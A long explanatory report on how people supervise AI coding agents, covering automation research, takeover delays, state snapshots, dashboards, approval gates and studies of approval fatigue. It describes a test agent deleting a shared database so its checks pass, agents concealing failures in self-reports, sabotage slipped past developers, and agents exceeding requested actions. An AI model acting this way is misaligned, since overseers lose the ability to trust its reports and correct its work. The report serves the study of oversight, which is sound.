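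Jamieson and Skraaning also doubt that designers can always say which of two systems is more automated. They cite a report for the US Federal Aviation Administration on airlines that had based their policies on a fixed ranking of automation levels. Several dropped the ranking because pilots switch the autopilot, automatic throttle and other functions on and off separately, in combinations that have no natural order. Similarly, an AI agent that may edit any file but has to ask before running commands is not clearly more or less automated than one with the opposite permissions.

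Even where the conundrum holds, it doesn't rule out automation, because a more reliable system can leave fewer failures unrescued even with a weaker supervisor. Suppose a system fails once in 100 hours and its supervisor rescues nine failures out of ten. One failure then goes unrescued every 1,000 hours. A better system fails once in 10,000 hours, but its supervisor has lost track of what it is doing and rescues only half the failures. One failure then goes unrescued every 20,000 hours, a twentieth as many. The second system is still worse overall if its unrescued failures do more than 20 times as much damage, which is possible when it works alone for longer and on more things. It would also be a mistake to keep counting on its supervisor to rescue nine failures out of ten.

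### The steps of a takeover

To take over from an automated system, a person has to notice that something is wrong, reorient themselves, act, and then stabilise the situation. Each step can fail even if the earlier ones went well.

De Winter and Stanton studied people who drove with automation while doing a second task. The drivers responded quickly to a stop sign, a pedestrian or a braking car, but often failed to react when the automation failed while their car was moving slowly. A pedestrian is easy to notice, but a slow car with failed automation may look much like one with working automation. Breaking Defense, a military news site, describes a fatal crash in which a Tesla on Autopilot apparently could not tell a white trailer from the bright sky behind it, and neither the car nor the driver braked. A system can't warn its supervisor about a problem it hasn't detected, so the supervisor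 has to notice the problem unaided.

Reorienting is hard even when the warning is impossible to miss. In 2009, over the Atlantic, the airspeed sensors on Air France Flight 447 froze, and the autopilot disengaged and gave the pilots full control. They knew at once that they had to fly the aircraft but, as Breaking Defense recounts, could not work out what had happened or what effect their actions were having. The junior pilot kept pulling back on the stick until the aircraft stalled, and all 228 people on board died. The automation would have overridden such an input in normal flight, but not in the emergency mode. The pilots had met that mode only in simulators, so they had to adjust to different rules as well as a different situation.

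Takeover continues after the driver's first action. Schwarz, in a paper on automated driving, cites data showing that drivers taking over from a highly automated car may need about 15 seconds to regain control, and as many as 40 before the car is fully stable. At 100 kilometres an hour, a car travels about 420 metres in 15 seconds and 1.1 kilometres in 40. A test that measures only the time until the driver touches the wheel would therefore make takeover look much faster than it is.

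Bainbridge's account of faded skill helps explain why the last step is slow. An out-of-practice operator has to wait and see what each action does. If the reading still looks wrong, they can't easily tell whether the process is faulty or they have misjudged the correction, and every further correction adds work. Likewise, if orders are still missing after the developer loads the backup, they may not know whether the backup is incomplete or the test agent has emptied the database again.

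Whether a takeover is worth planning for depends on how much time is available. Bainbridge considers manual shutdown usable if the process can run on for several minutes while the operator works out what is happening. Failures that develop within a few seconds need a reliable automatic response, and if engineers can't build one and the consequences of failure are unacceptable, she says they shouldn't build the process. For failures that develop at speeds between these, operators may be able to gain time with responses they have practised until they no longer need to think about them. The driving figures fit this division, since a driver who needs 15 seconds can't be relied on to prevent a collision that is five seconds away.

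Someone supervising several vehicles remotely has extra work to do before taking over. Unlike a driver, who is already in the car that needs help, the remote supervisor must first find out which vehicle it is, then where it is and what surrounds it. Many supervisors of AI agents face the same extra step.

### The Patriot shootdowns of 2003

In 2003, US Army crews operated the Patriot, a ground-based system that shoots down missiles and aircraft. Breaking Defense counts 11 launches, two of which destroyed allied aircraft while people were formally in charge of the system.

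The first aircraft shot down was a British Tornado, and its two crew members, Kevin Main and David Williams, died. The Patriot batteries were in automatic mode, in which the system fired at incoming threats unless a person overrode it. Much of the software came from an earlier programme to intercept nuclear missiles high in the atmosphere, where almost every radar contact would be hostile and missing one could kill millions. The Patriot worked lower down, among many friendly aircraft, but its software was still biased towards shooting. According to John Hawley, an Army engineering psychologist who worked with the Patriot for 35 years, neither the Army's leaders nor the operators understood this. The operators could veto a shot but had little basis for deciding when to do so, and the system's reputation from the 1991 Gulf War gave them a reason not to.

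The Army then tried to put people in control. Crews left the automatic engagement mode on so that the system would keep tracking threats, but put the launchers on standby. Later a sensor glitch caused a false report of an incoming Scud missile, and the battalion's tactical director gave the order "bring your launchers to ready". He meant that the crew should prepare to fire, but bringing the launchers to ready reconnected them to the fire-control computer, which was still in automatic mode and sent them an order to fire. They shot down a US Navy F-18 and killed its pilot, Nathan White.

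In the second shootdown a person did intervene, which released the missile. The director knew that the launchers were on standby but apparently didn't anticipate what the computer would do once they came off it. In situation-awareness terms, this was mainly a failure of projection. A supervisor could make the same mistake by restoring a paused agent's database access while the agent still has a deletion in its queue.

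The case doesn't separate lost awareness from poor training, because nobody had taught the operators how the software weighed its risks. Hawley concludes that an automated system with a badly trained crew is in practice fully automated. Richard and colleagues make a similar point about AI agents in military command, arguing that the mere presence of an operator does not establish human oversight. They reviewed 240 testing practices and named supervisability as one of the things that agents strain. But they left its assessment to later work, partly because it requires experiments with people, which their collection of methods didn't include.

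### From drivers to supervisors of agents

The causes of lost awareness probably apply to AI agents too, because they concern people more than machines. Someone who didn't make a decision doesn't have the reasons for it in mind, whether a controller, an autopilot or a language model made it. Endsley applies her conundrum to AI and expects AI to make it worse. People need a mental model of a system to know when to distrust it, and modern AI is opaque and may change after they have formed one. A developer who has spent six months learning what an agent gets wrong may have to learn it again when the vendor replaces the underlying model.

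Takeover times from driving don't transfer to supervising an agent, because a driver who looks up can see most of what matters, while a supervisor sees only the last few lines of several hours' work. Psychologists who study interruptions use the term "resumption lag" for the delay between returning to a task and doing something useful on it. Interrupted people usually return to their own work, with notes and half-finished steps they left themselves, but a supervisor returns to work that the agent has continued. They have to reconstruct what the agent did as well as remember what they wanted.

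The agent may also still be working. Suppose one agent has run unattended for three hours at 2.5 actions a minute, the average rate in the everyday logs discussed earlier. It has taken 450 actions, and if the supervisor needs five seconds to take in each one, the backlog alone takes 37.5 minutes to read. But new actions arrive during the reading, so the full time is:

*catch-up time = backlog × reading time per action / (1 − new actions per minute × reading time per action)*

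A supervisor would need 47 minutes to catch up on the actions of one agent and five hours to catch up on three. With five agents, the supervisor would never catch up, because new actions arrive faster than the supervisor can read them. Pausing the three agents first would cut the five hours to just under two.

A supervisor who can safely pause the agents has an advantage over a driver, who can't pause the road, and may take as long to reorient as the work requires. However, a pause halfway through a task can itself do harm. The calculation also counts only reading time. Five seconds is enough to register that an agent ran a command, but often not enough to judge whether it should have. Good summaries would shorten the backlog, provided that they include rare but important actions, such as the one deletion among 450 actions. In 2022 the National Academies listed ways to regain awareness of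 highly automated AI systems as a research gap, and noted that greater transparency helps only after the person has turned their attention to the system.

Developers seem to take shortcuts when they supervise coding agents. Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu interviewed experienced developers who do this work, and Mitchell and colleagues summarise the findings. The developers treated an agent's plan as a "faithful proxy" for what it would do, and assumed that code was correct if it passed its tests. They became mentally distant from the code they had to review and found even simple problems harder to fix. They could also rely too heavily on an agent for work just outside their expertise, such as code in an unfamiliar programming language.

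Both shortcuts save time and are often right, but they would have failed with the test agent. Its plan would not have mentioned deleting anything, and its checks passed only because it had deleted something. The interviews show directly how developers oversee agents, but not how often the shortcuts let errors through. When time is limited, it may be sensible for a developer to skip the details of a reliable agent's work.

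Handing work to agents may not reduce the supervisor's workload. According to *Task partitioning effects in semi automated human machine system performance* (2014), automation can harm the performance of the whole system if it only makes the operator's load more diffuse. Bainbridge cites an experiment by Ephrath in which computer help made performance worse, because the operators made the decisions anyway and also had to check the computer. Similarly, a developer who mentally rewrites every function an agent produces is still doing the work as well as checking the agent's. Skipping that step reduces the work but leaves the developer knowing less about the code.

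### Does oversight wear down the overseer?

Mitchell and colleagues argue that "oversight degrades the overseer". People who use agents have fewer occasions to look for evidence, consider alternatives and solve problems themselves, so the abilities they need for oversight weaken. Repeated permission requests also cause approval fatigue. Overseers then approve more readily, and if developers train new systems on those approvals, the systems may learn to produce confident, easily skimmed output that is even harder to question.

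The paper argues a position and reports no new experiment, and some of its claims are much better supported than others. The best evidence specific to agents concerns what overseers do now. The interviews document the shortcuts and the distance from the code, and Mitchell and colleagues also quote developers who find approving and correcting agents stultifying. Passi co-wrote both the interview study and the position paper, so the two are not fully independent. Neither source follows the same people over time, so they can show that overseers take shortcuts but not that these people were once better at oversight or that overseeing agents made them worse.

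Evidence that skills decline comes mostly from other uses of AI and from older automation. Mitchell and colleagues cite research in which people who wrote essays with a language model showed reduced brain connectivity. Writing an essay with help differs from supervising an agent, and lower connectivity during a task doesn't establish a lasting loss of ability. Evidence from aviation and process control applies only by analogy, but the analogy is good because those operators also had to watch a capable system and occasionally intervene when it failed. The training loop is a plausible prediction, but it would require overseers to get worse, their weaker approvals to enter the training data, and developers to have no better measure of quality.

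Mitchell and colleagues argue against the view that people will simply adapt to agents as they adapted to search engines. They say a search engine returns documents for the user to judge, whereas an agent takes actions that the user has to authorise while a longer plan is already under way. Aviation gives their argument some support. Endsley cites a study that found 26 automation-related accidents among major airlines between 1972 and 2013 in which pilots struggled to understand what the automation was doing. Pilots train intensively and had decades to adapt, yet the problem persisted. The count doesn't show whether the problem became rarer per flight, so adaptation may still have helped a good deal.

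The slogan may also be wrong about the cause. In Bainbridge's account, operators lose their skill because they stop controlling the process, not because they watch it. If the same is true of people who supervise agents, a developer who supervises agents in the morning and writes code by hand in the afternoon should keep much of their skill, while one who delegates everything without overseeing it should lose skill as fast as a full-time supervisor. Mitchell and colleagues themselves recommend regular work without AI. If sustained supervision also wears out people's attention, supervisors will need breaks and rotation as well as practice.

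An experiment could distinguish these explanations. Mitchell and colleagues propose planting known errors in agents' output to check whether overseers catch them. Researchers could run this test for a year with developers who only supervise agents, developers who also write code by hand, and developers who delegate without reviewing. If the first two groups began equally skilled and only the first got worse at catching the errors, the cause would be lost practice. If both got worse, even when rested, the claim that oversight itself causes the decline would have much better support.

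## Showing the state of many agents at once

By 10:31 the developer with three agents had all the information needed to explain the missing orders, but it was scattered across two windows and a database. A display for a multi-agent system has to gather that information, put it in the right order and leave out nearly everything else, and it can fail at any of these steps.

### What the picture has to contain

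A supervisor may need to know eight things about the system's state. The table shows each one at 10:23, when the server agent reported that the bug no longer occurred.

| Part of the state | In the example at 10:23 |
|---|---|
| Agents running | The website, server and test agents, with no helpers |
| Goals | Add a dark theme, find the cause of double charges, write payment tests |
| Permissions | The test agent may delete records in the shared database |
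| Pending actions | A scheduled job will overwrite the only backup at 10:40 |
| Dependencies | The server agent's search relies on the orders in the database |
| Messages | The server agent has just reported that the bug is gone |
| Shared resources | Two agents and the whole team use the same database |
| Changes already made | The test agent deleted all the orders at 10:09 |

The developer's windows showed the agents, their goals and the latest message, but little else. The urgency came from the backup job, which belonged to no agent, so a display that listed only agents would not have shown it.

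A one-word status such as "running" gives a supervisor little information about an agent's state. *Agent Status Protocol (ASP)* (Gosmar, Coin and colleagues, 2026) proposes a common format in which agents report their state along five dimensions: lifecycle, health, task, floor (whose turn it is to speak in a shared conversation) and governance (restrictions such as quarantine). An agent can therefore report that it is online, in poor health, working on a task and waiting for its turn, all at once. A basic health check can't distinguish an agent waiting for approval from one whose model provider is refusing its requests, because both programs are still running.

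A crashed agent can't answer a request for its status. In the proposal, agents therefore send regular heartbeats, small signals that they are still running, and a server marks an agent as unreachable when its heartbeats stop. The server can also flag an agent that is running but making no progress, and some reports from supervisors and safeguards override what the agent reports about itself. The protocol is an early draft that no standards body has reviewed. It leaves out the content of prompts and replies to keep the server from becoming a second store of sensitive text, so the server agent would have looked healthy at 10:23.

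*AZOWL AgentOps* (2026), which describes a system for managing deployed agents, makes the same distinction. A heartbeat shows that an agent has reported recently, but to judge what the agent did, an operator needs records of what it was allowed to do and evidence of the result, including a receipt from the affected service if there is one.

### A picture that never existed

Correct status reports can together mislead a supervisor who reads them one after another. Suppose the team now lets only one agent at a time change the shared database. That agent holds a write key, which it can pass to another agent in a message. At 10:45 the developer wants to load the backup and first checks that no agent can write.

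| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 10:45:00 | The developer reads the server agent's status: no key |
| 10:45:02 | The test agent sends the key to the server agent |
| 10:45:03 | The key arrives |
| 10:45:05 | The developer reads the test agent's status: no key |

Both readings are accurate, but together they describe a system with no key, and the system was never in that state. The developer loads the backup while the server agent is free to write to the database. If the developer had read the test agent before the server agent, both would have appeared to hold the key, and the developer would have concluded that there were two keys.

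Reading both agents at the same instant wouldn't fully solve this. Halfway between 10:45:02 and 10:45:03, neither agent has the key because it is in a message that hasn't arrived yet. The picture therefore has to include messages in transit as well as the agents.

The problem gets worse with more agents. A supervisor who spends one second on each of 20 agents needs 20 seconds to check them all. If each agent works at the everyday rate given earlier, 2.5 actions a minute, together they take about 17 actions in that time. Any of those actions could make an earlier reading out of date.

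### Chandy and Lamport's snapshot

The computer scientists K. Mani Chandy and Leslie Lamport solved this problem for networks of computers in *Distributed Snapshots* (1985). Their algorithm records the state of every process, and of every channel that carries messages between processes, without stopping the work. It relies on a marker, a special message whose only purpose is to separate earlier messages from later ones. With agents as the processes, it works like this:

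1. One agent starts by recording its own state. It then sends a marker on each of its outgoing channels before it sends anything else on them.
2. When another agent receives its first marker, it records its own state and records the channel that delivered the marker as empty. It then sends markers on all its own outgoing channels, again before anything else.
3. After recording its state, each agent keeps a list of the messages that arrive on every other incoming channel until a marker arrives there too. The snapshot counts these messages as in transit.
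4. The snapshot is complete when every agent has received a marker on every incoming channel.

In the example, the server agent starts the snapshot at 10:45:00 by recording that it has no key and sending a marker to the test agent. The test agent sends the key at 10:45:02, and the server agent receives it at 10:45:03. When the marker reaches the test agent at 10:45:04, the test agent records that it has no key and sends back a marker, which arrives at 10:45:06. Because the key arrived after the server agent recorded its own state but before the test agent's marker arrived, the server agent records the key as in transit. The finished snapshot contains exactly one key, on its way to the server agent.

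The method works because each channel delivers messages in order, so a marker arrives after every message sent before the sender recorded its state and ahead of every message sent later. The snapshot therefore never shows a message as received but not sent.

The combination of states that the snapshot records may never have existed either. Suppose the server agent recorded its state at 10:45:00 and renamed a file at 10:45:01, and the key was not in transit until after the renaming. The snapshot shows the key in transit but the file under its old name. The renaming had no effect on the test agent, so the two events could have happened in the other order. Chandy and Lamport proved that the recorded state is always one the system could have passed through between its real states at the start and end of the snapshot. Reading the agents in turn gives no such guarantee, since it can show a system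 without a key, which no order of events could have produced.

This makes snapshots very good at finding conditions that last once they arise. If a snapshot shows the website agent and the server agent each waiting for the other, with no message on the way and nobody else able to release them, they are still stuck when the snapshot is complete. Snapshots are much less useful for conditions that change. The snapshot correctly shows the key in transit, but by the time the developer reads it, the server agent has the key and may be writing. The developer has to take the key away or pause the agents before loading the backup.

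### Channels nobody listed

The original algorithm assumes that agents and channels are known in advance, that markers can reach every agent, that channels deliver every message once and in order, and that no agent crashes during the snapshot. Systems of AI agents can break all these assumptions, and the one about known channels is probably the hardest to satisfy.

The deletion affected the server agent through the database, without any message from the test agent. Engineers can deal with this by treating the database as another process, with its own state and a channel to each agent that uses it. They would have to do the same for shared folders, code repositories, ticket systems and anything else that one agent can change and another can read. If they overlook one, the snapshot will omit its state but still look complete. The list of processes and channels can also become wrong during a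 run. Richard and colleagues point out that agents may choose their sources and tools, or gain subagents, only once they are running. In the 2026 Hugging Face intrusion, agents exchanged messages on a board nobody had approved.

A simpler approach is to send every message through one central queue. *Interactive Debugging and Steering of Multi-Agent AI Systems* (Epperson, Fourney and colleagues, 2025) describes AGDebugger, a tool for teams of agents that work this way. A person can see which messages are waiting, pause the queue or release messages one at a time. The tool also saves each agent's state before the system processes a new message.

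For an agent that browses the web, AGDebugger saves the page's address and the position on it, but not the state of the browser's scripts or the website's servers, which the engineers don't control. Epperson and colleagues call this "good enough", since the agent looks at the page again before it continues. That is reasonable for their agent, which looked up baseball statistics, but riskier for one that has just pressed a "pay" button.

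### From logs to dashboards

A snapshot shows the agents' current state but not how they reached it. To trace that history, a supervisor depends on several layers of records, each more condensed than the one below it.

Logs, the bottom layer, can list every command, message and result, but they are far too long to use as they are. Epperson and colleagues studied two failed tasks, both simple lookup questions, on which five agents exchanged 71 and 90 messages. The logs ran to 6,368 and 7,230 words, around half an hour's reading each. *Transect* (2026), which presents a tool for reading long runs, describes much larger cases, in which agents may work for days or weeks, generate billions of tokens and delegate to hundreds of subagents.

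Even with a complete, readable log from each agent, a reviewer can struggle to work out what the whole system did. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) calls this "oversight illegibility". The planning and discussion behind a decision may be spread over several agents, so no single log contains all of it.

A trace connects events by giving every step an identifier and recording which earlier step caused it, so a reviewer can follow a request from the first instruction through each tool call to the result. OpenTelemetry, a widely used open standard, divides a trace into spans, each covering one operation. Gosmar and colleagues describe two gaps that matter for live supervision. First, programs export a span only when the operation finishes, so an operation that hangs doesn't appear. Second, a missing span could mean that nothing happened, that the system kept only a sample of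 the spans, or that the agent stopped running.

Traces also fall short in the developer's case because they follow calls, and the test agent never called the server agent. The deletion would be in one trace and the empty search in another, with no link between them. To connect the two, the system would need a history of the database showing which agent read or changed each table and when.

Summaries make the record short enough to read, but they also carry the greatest risk of giving a misleading picture. Mitchell and colleagues cite research showing that agents can misreport their own behaviour, including by concealing failures. Having a second model summarise the logs at least avoids relying on the first agent's account. But a summary can mislead even if everything in it is true. "Cleared leftover records; all payment tests pass" would be a fair description of the test agent's work at 10:09,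 and most developers would read it without alarm.

Researchers can test whether a summary keeps the right details. *What Did the Agent Actually Do?* (2026) introduces AgentMonBench, a benchmark for methods that direct people to the decisions in an agent's work that need checking. One part covers requirements the agent left out, which are particularly hard to summarise because there is no event to report. Another covers substitutions that change what the code means.

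Dashboards reduce the record further, to a few colours and words per agent. *AgentGUI* (2026) displays agents as workers at desks in a pixel-art office, with an activity feed, a timeline and a console for each desk. This layout makes it easy to find an agent and see what it is doing, but has no obvious place to show what happens between agents. In the developer's case, all three agents would have looked busy, and no desk would have represented the database.

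Links to the raw evidence let a supervisor check the condensed layers. Clicking a status card might open the terminal output or the changed files. The links keep the details available, but the supervisor has to suspect a problem before clicking, and then spend time reading. The source of the evidence also matters, because the test agent's terminal shows that the payment checks passed, while the database's count of orders shows why.

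### ParallelPilot: what the developers already did

The most relevant test of such a display is the ParallelPilot study by Long and colleagues, which began with the 14 developer interviews mentioned earlier. The researchers grouped what the developers did into five practices: planning, isolating, logging, observing and triaging.

Planning meant dividing the work, choosing one task to watch closely and preparing the files and instructions each agent would need. Isolating meant keeping agents away from each other's files. One developer let agents overlap in one code repository and spent longer reconciling the differences than it would have taken to do the tasks one after another. Seven of the 14 developers kept written logs of decisions and results, partly because they forgot what they had asked for. After concentrating on another window, one developer could no longer remember or find the instructions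 for the first. Another said, "I'm not looking at code," and relied on the written summaries instead.

Ten developers arranged their screens to show every agent's session at once, while four gave each agent a full screen and switched between them. Both groups missed updates when they looked away. The developers often decided which agent needed attention first by watching for a spinner to stop. They usually stepped in when an agent finished, asked a question, hit an error or took longer than expected.

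The test agent's deletion at 10:09 produced none of the four, and it also silenced the errors from the failing checks.

### ParallelPilot: the experiment

The researchers turned the five practices into a tool that runs alongside the developer's usual coding agents. Before the work starts, it analyses the tasks and warns if two would change the same file or one needs another's result. During the work, it keeps the raw records, a medium-length account of each session and a brief summary. A dashboard updates about every 2.5 seconds and shows which tasks are done, running and next. If an agent has a question, its card turns yellow and blinks, and a button opens the terminal where the developer can answer.

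Sixteen developers each worked on two small apps, one with ParallelPilot and one without it. The researchers varied the order and which app went with which setup. In each session the developer had 20 minutes for six tickets, including a pair that changed the same file and a pair in which one depended on the other. Without ParallelPilot, developers used GitHub Copilot and could still open several sessions, ask it for a plan and keep notes. The table shows average results, with ratings on a scale from 1 to 7.

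| Measure | Without ParallelPilot | With ParallelPilot |
|---|---|---|
| Tickets completed, out of six | 4.19 | 5.69 |
| Tickets completed per minute | 0.272 | 0.445 |
| Most agents in use at once | 2.31 | 3.25 |
| Mental effort of tracking agents | 4.63 | 2.75 |
| Noticing when agents finished or needed the developer | 3.63 | 6.19 |
| Clear picture of overall progress | 3.44 | 6.06 |
| Knowing what each agent was working on | 4.00 | 5.06 |
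| Interventions redirected the agent | 3.94 | 4.13 |
| Feeling in control | 3.94 | 4.31 |

The rise in tickets per minute is the 63% gain mentioned earlier, and developers also ran about one more agent at their busiest moment. ParallelPilot clearly improved their sense of the whole. It may also have improved their knowledge of what each agent was doing, but that result was only borderline significant after the researchers corrected for multiple comparisons. The last two rows show no statistically significant change, so the tool had no detectable effect on developers' sense of control.

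Long and colleagues offer two explanations. First, a developer who sees that an agent needs attention still has to work out what to do, which may require a close look at the code. Second, the tool took over the bookkeeping that had kept developers familiar with the work. Some said that switching between windows and piecing together what each agent had done refreshed their memory, and one described using ParallelPilot as "giving up my internal representation". Another admitted that they tended to keep moving forward without inspecting much.

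The second explanation fits Bainbridge's account of plant operators, who built their picture of a process by making the decisions themselves. But the evidence for it is a handful of interview comments. The result could also have a simpler explanation, because the sample was small and a developer who spends 20 minutes on easy tickets may hardly need to redirect an agent.

The researchers checked that the changes existed but didn't ask anyone to review the code, so they can't say whether the faster work was equally good. They also can't separate the dashboard's effect from that of the planning tool, which may have produced much of the productivity gain by keeping agents from interfering with each other. But the experiment may also underestimate the gain. Fourteen of the 16 developers finished all six tickets with ParallelPilot and had none left to do, and six of the eight who used it first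 said they applied what they had learned when they later worked without it.

Twenty minutes is also short compared with much real work. Five of the 14 researchers recruited for *Atlas* (2026), all of whom use AI agents, said their typical runs lasted four hours or more. A developer would forget more over four hours, which could make a good record more valuable and the loss of first-hand knowledge more serious. By contrast, *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) reports that the 17 developers it studied gave agents fairly small tasks, which made live monitoring optional and later review easier. For tasks like those, a live dashboard may matter less than a good record of what changed.

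### When people can rewind the agents

AGDebugger gives people more direct control than ParallelPilot does. A user can return the team to an earlier message between agents, edit it and see what changes. A chart shows where each new attempt branches off. Editing and rerunning this way addresses a complaint that developers made in interviews with Epperson and colleagues. Agents would often start well and then get stuck on one step, and testing a fix meant starting over.

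The researchers first asked six people to find the errors in two failed runs, giving them 15 minutes for each. They used the full tool for one run and a version without resets or the overview chart for the other. Five of the six preferred the full tool, but their descriptions of the errors were equally good with both. They spent about ten of the 15 minutes reading before they tried any edits, so the tool hadn't removed the slowest part of understanding what went wrong.

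Eight other people then had 30 minutes to steer a failed run to the correct answer. They started with a list of the errors the first group had found. They rated the reset feature 4.9 out of 5, but only two of the eight succeeded.

ParallelPilot's users had a better overview but no greater sense of control. AGDebugger's users had much more control, but they mostly still failed. The agents probably explain part of that failure. One recurring error was the web agent misreading a table, which clearer instructions can't always fix. The agents were also built on models from 2025 or earlier, so people might well do better with current ones. The AGDebugger study is too small to give a reliable success rate, but it shows that people can like a control, use it repeatedly and still not get the result they want.

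Results from longer deployments are also mixed. Long and colleagues describe a six-week trial by Kitano and colleagues (2026) of a dashboard for three research agents working at the same time. Running the agents in parallel increased the burden of oversight, and the information overwhelmed users until the researchers sorted the traces into categories. By contrast, in three trials of DoubleAgents, each lasting a week, the monitoring support saved time and reduced the effort of reviewing. DoubleAgents is a tool that helps people organise events with several agents.

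### Does showing more help?

Human-factors researchers have studied a similar question as "transparency", meaning how much an automated system shows about what it is doing, why, and what it expects to happen. More information could improve awareness, but it takes time and effort to read.

Experiments on showing people an agent's reasoning have had mixed results. In *Intelligent Agent Transparency in Human-Agent Teaming for Multi-UxV Management* (2016), Mercado and colleagues had people manage several unmanned vehicles with an agent that recommended plans. People made better use of the recommendations when the display included the agent's reasoning and uncertainty, and neither their workload nor their response times increased. In another 2016 experiment, Wright and colleagues had people guide a convoy with the help of an agent whose route suggestions were often wrong. Seeing the agent's reasoning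 helped people reject bad suggestions, but adding more detail made them perform worse and again follow the agent too readily.

These results are compatible if the value of extra information depends on the decision it supports. An explanation of why a route looks safe helps someone decide whether to take it. Further detail that doesn't clearly favour either choice may just lead people to accept the agent's suggestion because that is easiest. This could also explain why ParallelPilot both raised awareness and reduced effort, since its dashboard meant people no longer had to search through several windows. A display that only gives people more to read would probably lower awareness and increase effort.

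Displaying the right information doesn't ensure that people act on it. Long and colleagues cite a study of more than 100 developers in which 94% failed to notice sabotage that a coding agent had put into their code. Explicit warnings from a monitor helped, but 56% still accepted the malicious code, and some said they hadn't dwelt on the alerts.

Mitchell and colleagues blame current systems for being built to display their own processing instead of what the person needs to know. Long and colleagues suggest matching the level of detail to the task, so that the display gives more detail about a change to a database's structure than about a corrected typo. In the developer's case, the display could have shown the number of orders in the shared database, now and an hour ago, in one short line next to the three agents.

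## Deciding when a person must look

A dashboard helps only someone who is looking at it. When the test agent emptied the shared database at 10:09, the developer with three agents was reading the website agent's files, and nothing prompted them to check on the test agent. There are four common ways to direct a supervisor's attention.

| Method | What triggers it | What the person sees | What the agent does meanwhile | How it fails |
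|---|---|---|---|---|
| Approval before each action | A rule that covers the next action | The proposed command or change | Waits | The person approves without reading |
| Periodic sampling | A clock or a random draw | A few past actions, or the current state | Keeps working | The harm happens between checks or outside the sample |
| Agent asks for help | The agent's own uncertainty | A question | Usually waits | The agent is wrong but not uncertain |
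| Monitor raises an alert | Another program's judgment of the agent's work | The flagged action and a reason | Waits, pauses or continues, depending on the design | The monitor misses the harm, or false alarms bury it |

An approval gate would have stopped the test agent at 10:09 and shown the developer a command for clearing a test database, but many developers would approve that command. A check every 7.7 minutes, the interval calculated earlier, would have revealed the loss by about 10:17 if it included the order count. The test agent would never have asked the developer, because it did not register any uncertainty. A monitor could have flagged the deletion only if it had information showing that the whole team used the database.

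### Approval gates and approval fatigue

*A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns* (2026) describes a typical approval gate. Deny rules block some actions, allow rules let low-risk ones through, and everything else goes to a person. The rules depend on whether anyone can undo the action and how much damage it could do.

Too many requests can cause approval fatigue. Claude Code users accepted 93% of permission prompts according to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, and 97% according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). But these high rates don't prove fatigue, because if one request in 10,000 is harmful, a perfect reviewer would approve 99.99% of them.

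The August article also reports that users reject 39% of the plans Claude proposes, but a plan gives people more to disagree with than a single command does. A better test of whether people are paying attention is to insert a request that nobody should approve and see who notices.

Anthropic ran a study with 1,053 paid testers, who knew they were being evaluated but not which behaviour the study measured. Once in each session, the researchers replaced the text of a permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Of the testers, 143 (13.6%) refused it. Testers caught about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. An automated check blocked 89% of the same commands.

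The decline within sessions is the best evidence here for fatigue. But most testers approved the command even when they had seen few prompts, which suggests that fatigue is only part of the problem. Anthropic had an interest in the result, because it published the study to explain why it was replacing manual prompts with its own automated check. The testers also weren't working on their own projects and had less to lose than the developer in the example. Even so, the true catch rate would have to be far higher than 13.6% before manual approval looked like a strong safeguard.

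Some people turn off the prompts altogether. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents damaging files and found that problems with user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 cases the agent acted without prompting the user, and in 31 the prompt didn't explain what the command would do to the user's files. Because the sample includes only accidents, it can't show how often automatic approval goes wrong.

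Repeated approvals are also a poor guide to what people want. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, points out that they may reflect habit, fatigue or a need to get on with the work rather than growing trust. Refusals can be just as hard to interpret. One practitioner refused several requests, watched the agent continue another way, and couldn't tell whether it was still within the limit they had tried to set.

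### Better prompts and standing rules

A permission prompt usually shows one action, but whether that action is harmful may depend on earlier ones. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a user who allows an agent to send only summary totals to an auditor. The agent copies raw invoice rows into a report and later asks to send that report to the auditor. The recipient is approved and the file name looks ordinary, so the user can't tell from the request that the report contains raw invoice rows.

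They showed 80 volunteers one of four kinds of prompt. Each volunteer judged 12 requests, half of them unsafe.

| Prompt | Unsafe requests approved | Harmless requests approved | Median decision time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 seconds |
| Exact details of the action | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 seconds |
| Details, the user's original limits and a full log | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 seconds |
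| The same facts, with the combined effect stated | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 seconds |

People clearly approved fewer unsafe requests when they had more information. The benefit of stating the combined effect is less certain. After adjustment, the estimated reduction in unsafe approvals was 7.9 percentage points compared with the log, but the plausible range ran from a reduction of 19.7 points to an increase of 3.8. With the best prompt, people took twice as long as with the simplest one and still approved nearly a quarter of the unsafe requests. Real supervisors would probably do worse, because they don't expect half of all requests to be dangerous.

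If people decide badly when a prompt interrupts them, they might do better by setting rules in advance. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, tested this with 113 people who had no professional software background. They supervised a simulated day of 18 actions, seven of which went beyond what the user had requested. One group approved every action, another relied on an automated reviewer, and a third set "allow", "ask" or "never" rules for spending, sending, deleting and reading private information.

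The rules gave the weakest protection. About 60% of the excessive actions went ahead in the group that used rules, compared with roughly 40% when people approved each action. Of the 148 that went ahead under rules, the rules allowed only 15, and people approved the other 133 when asked. People had chosen "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, so they still made most of the decisions.

This result doesn't fit well with a simple account of approval fatigue. The people with rules saw about 11 prompts instead of 18, yet approved more of the excessive actions. Perhaps they felt they had already made the main decision when they set the rules, but the experiment compared whole designs, so it can't show why. Showing people fewer prompts doesn't guarantee that they will consider the remaining ones carefully.

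### What experienced users do

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) has the best-known data on how supervision changes with experience. Anthropic's researchers used a privacy-preserving tool to analyse interactive Claude Code sessions. They measured how often users let Claude work without any manual approval, and how often users interrupted a turn, which lasts from when Claude starts working until it stops. The figures by experience cover only people who signed up after 19 September 2025.

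Users with fewer than 50 sessions turned on full automatic approval in about 20% of sessions, rising to over 40% by 750 sessions. Interruptions also rose, from 5% of turns among people with around ten sessions to about 9% among more experienced users.

According to Anthropic, experienced users stop approving every step and intervene when something needs their attention, which would make their supervision better targeted. Another possible explanation is that they mostly supervise less. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* leans toward this second explanation, stressing that experienced users give agents more freedom but don't intervene much more often.

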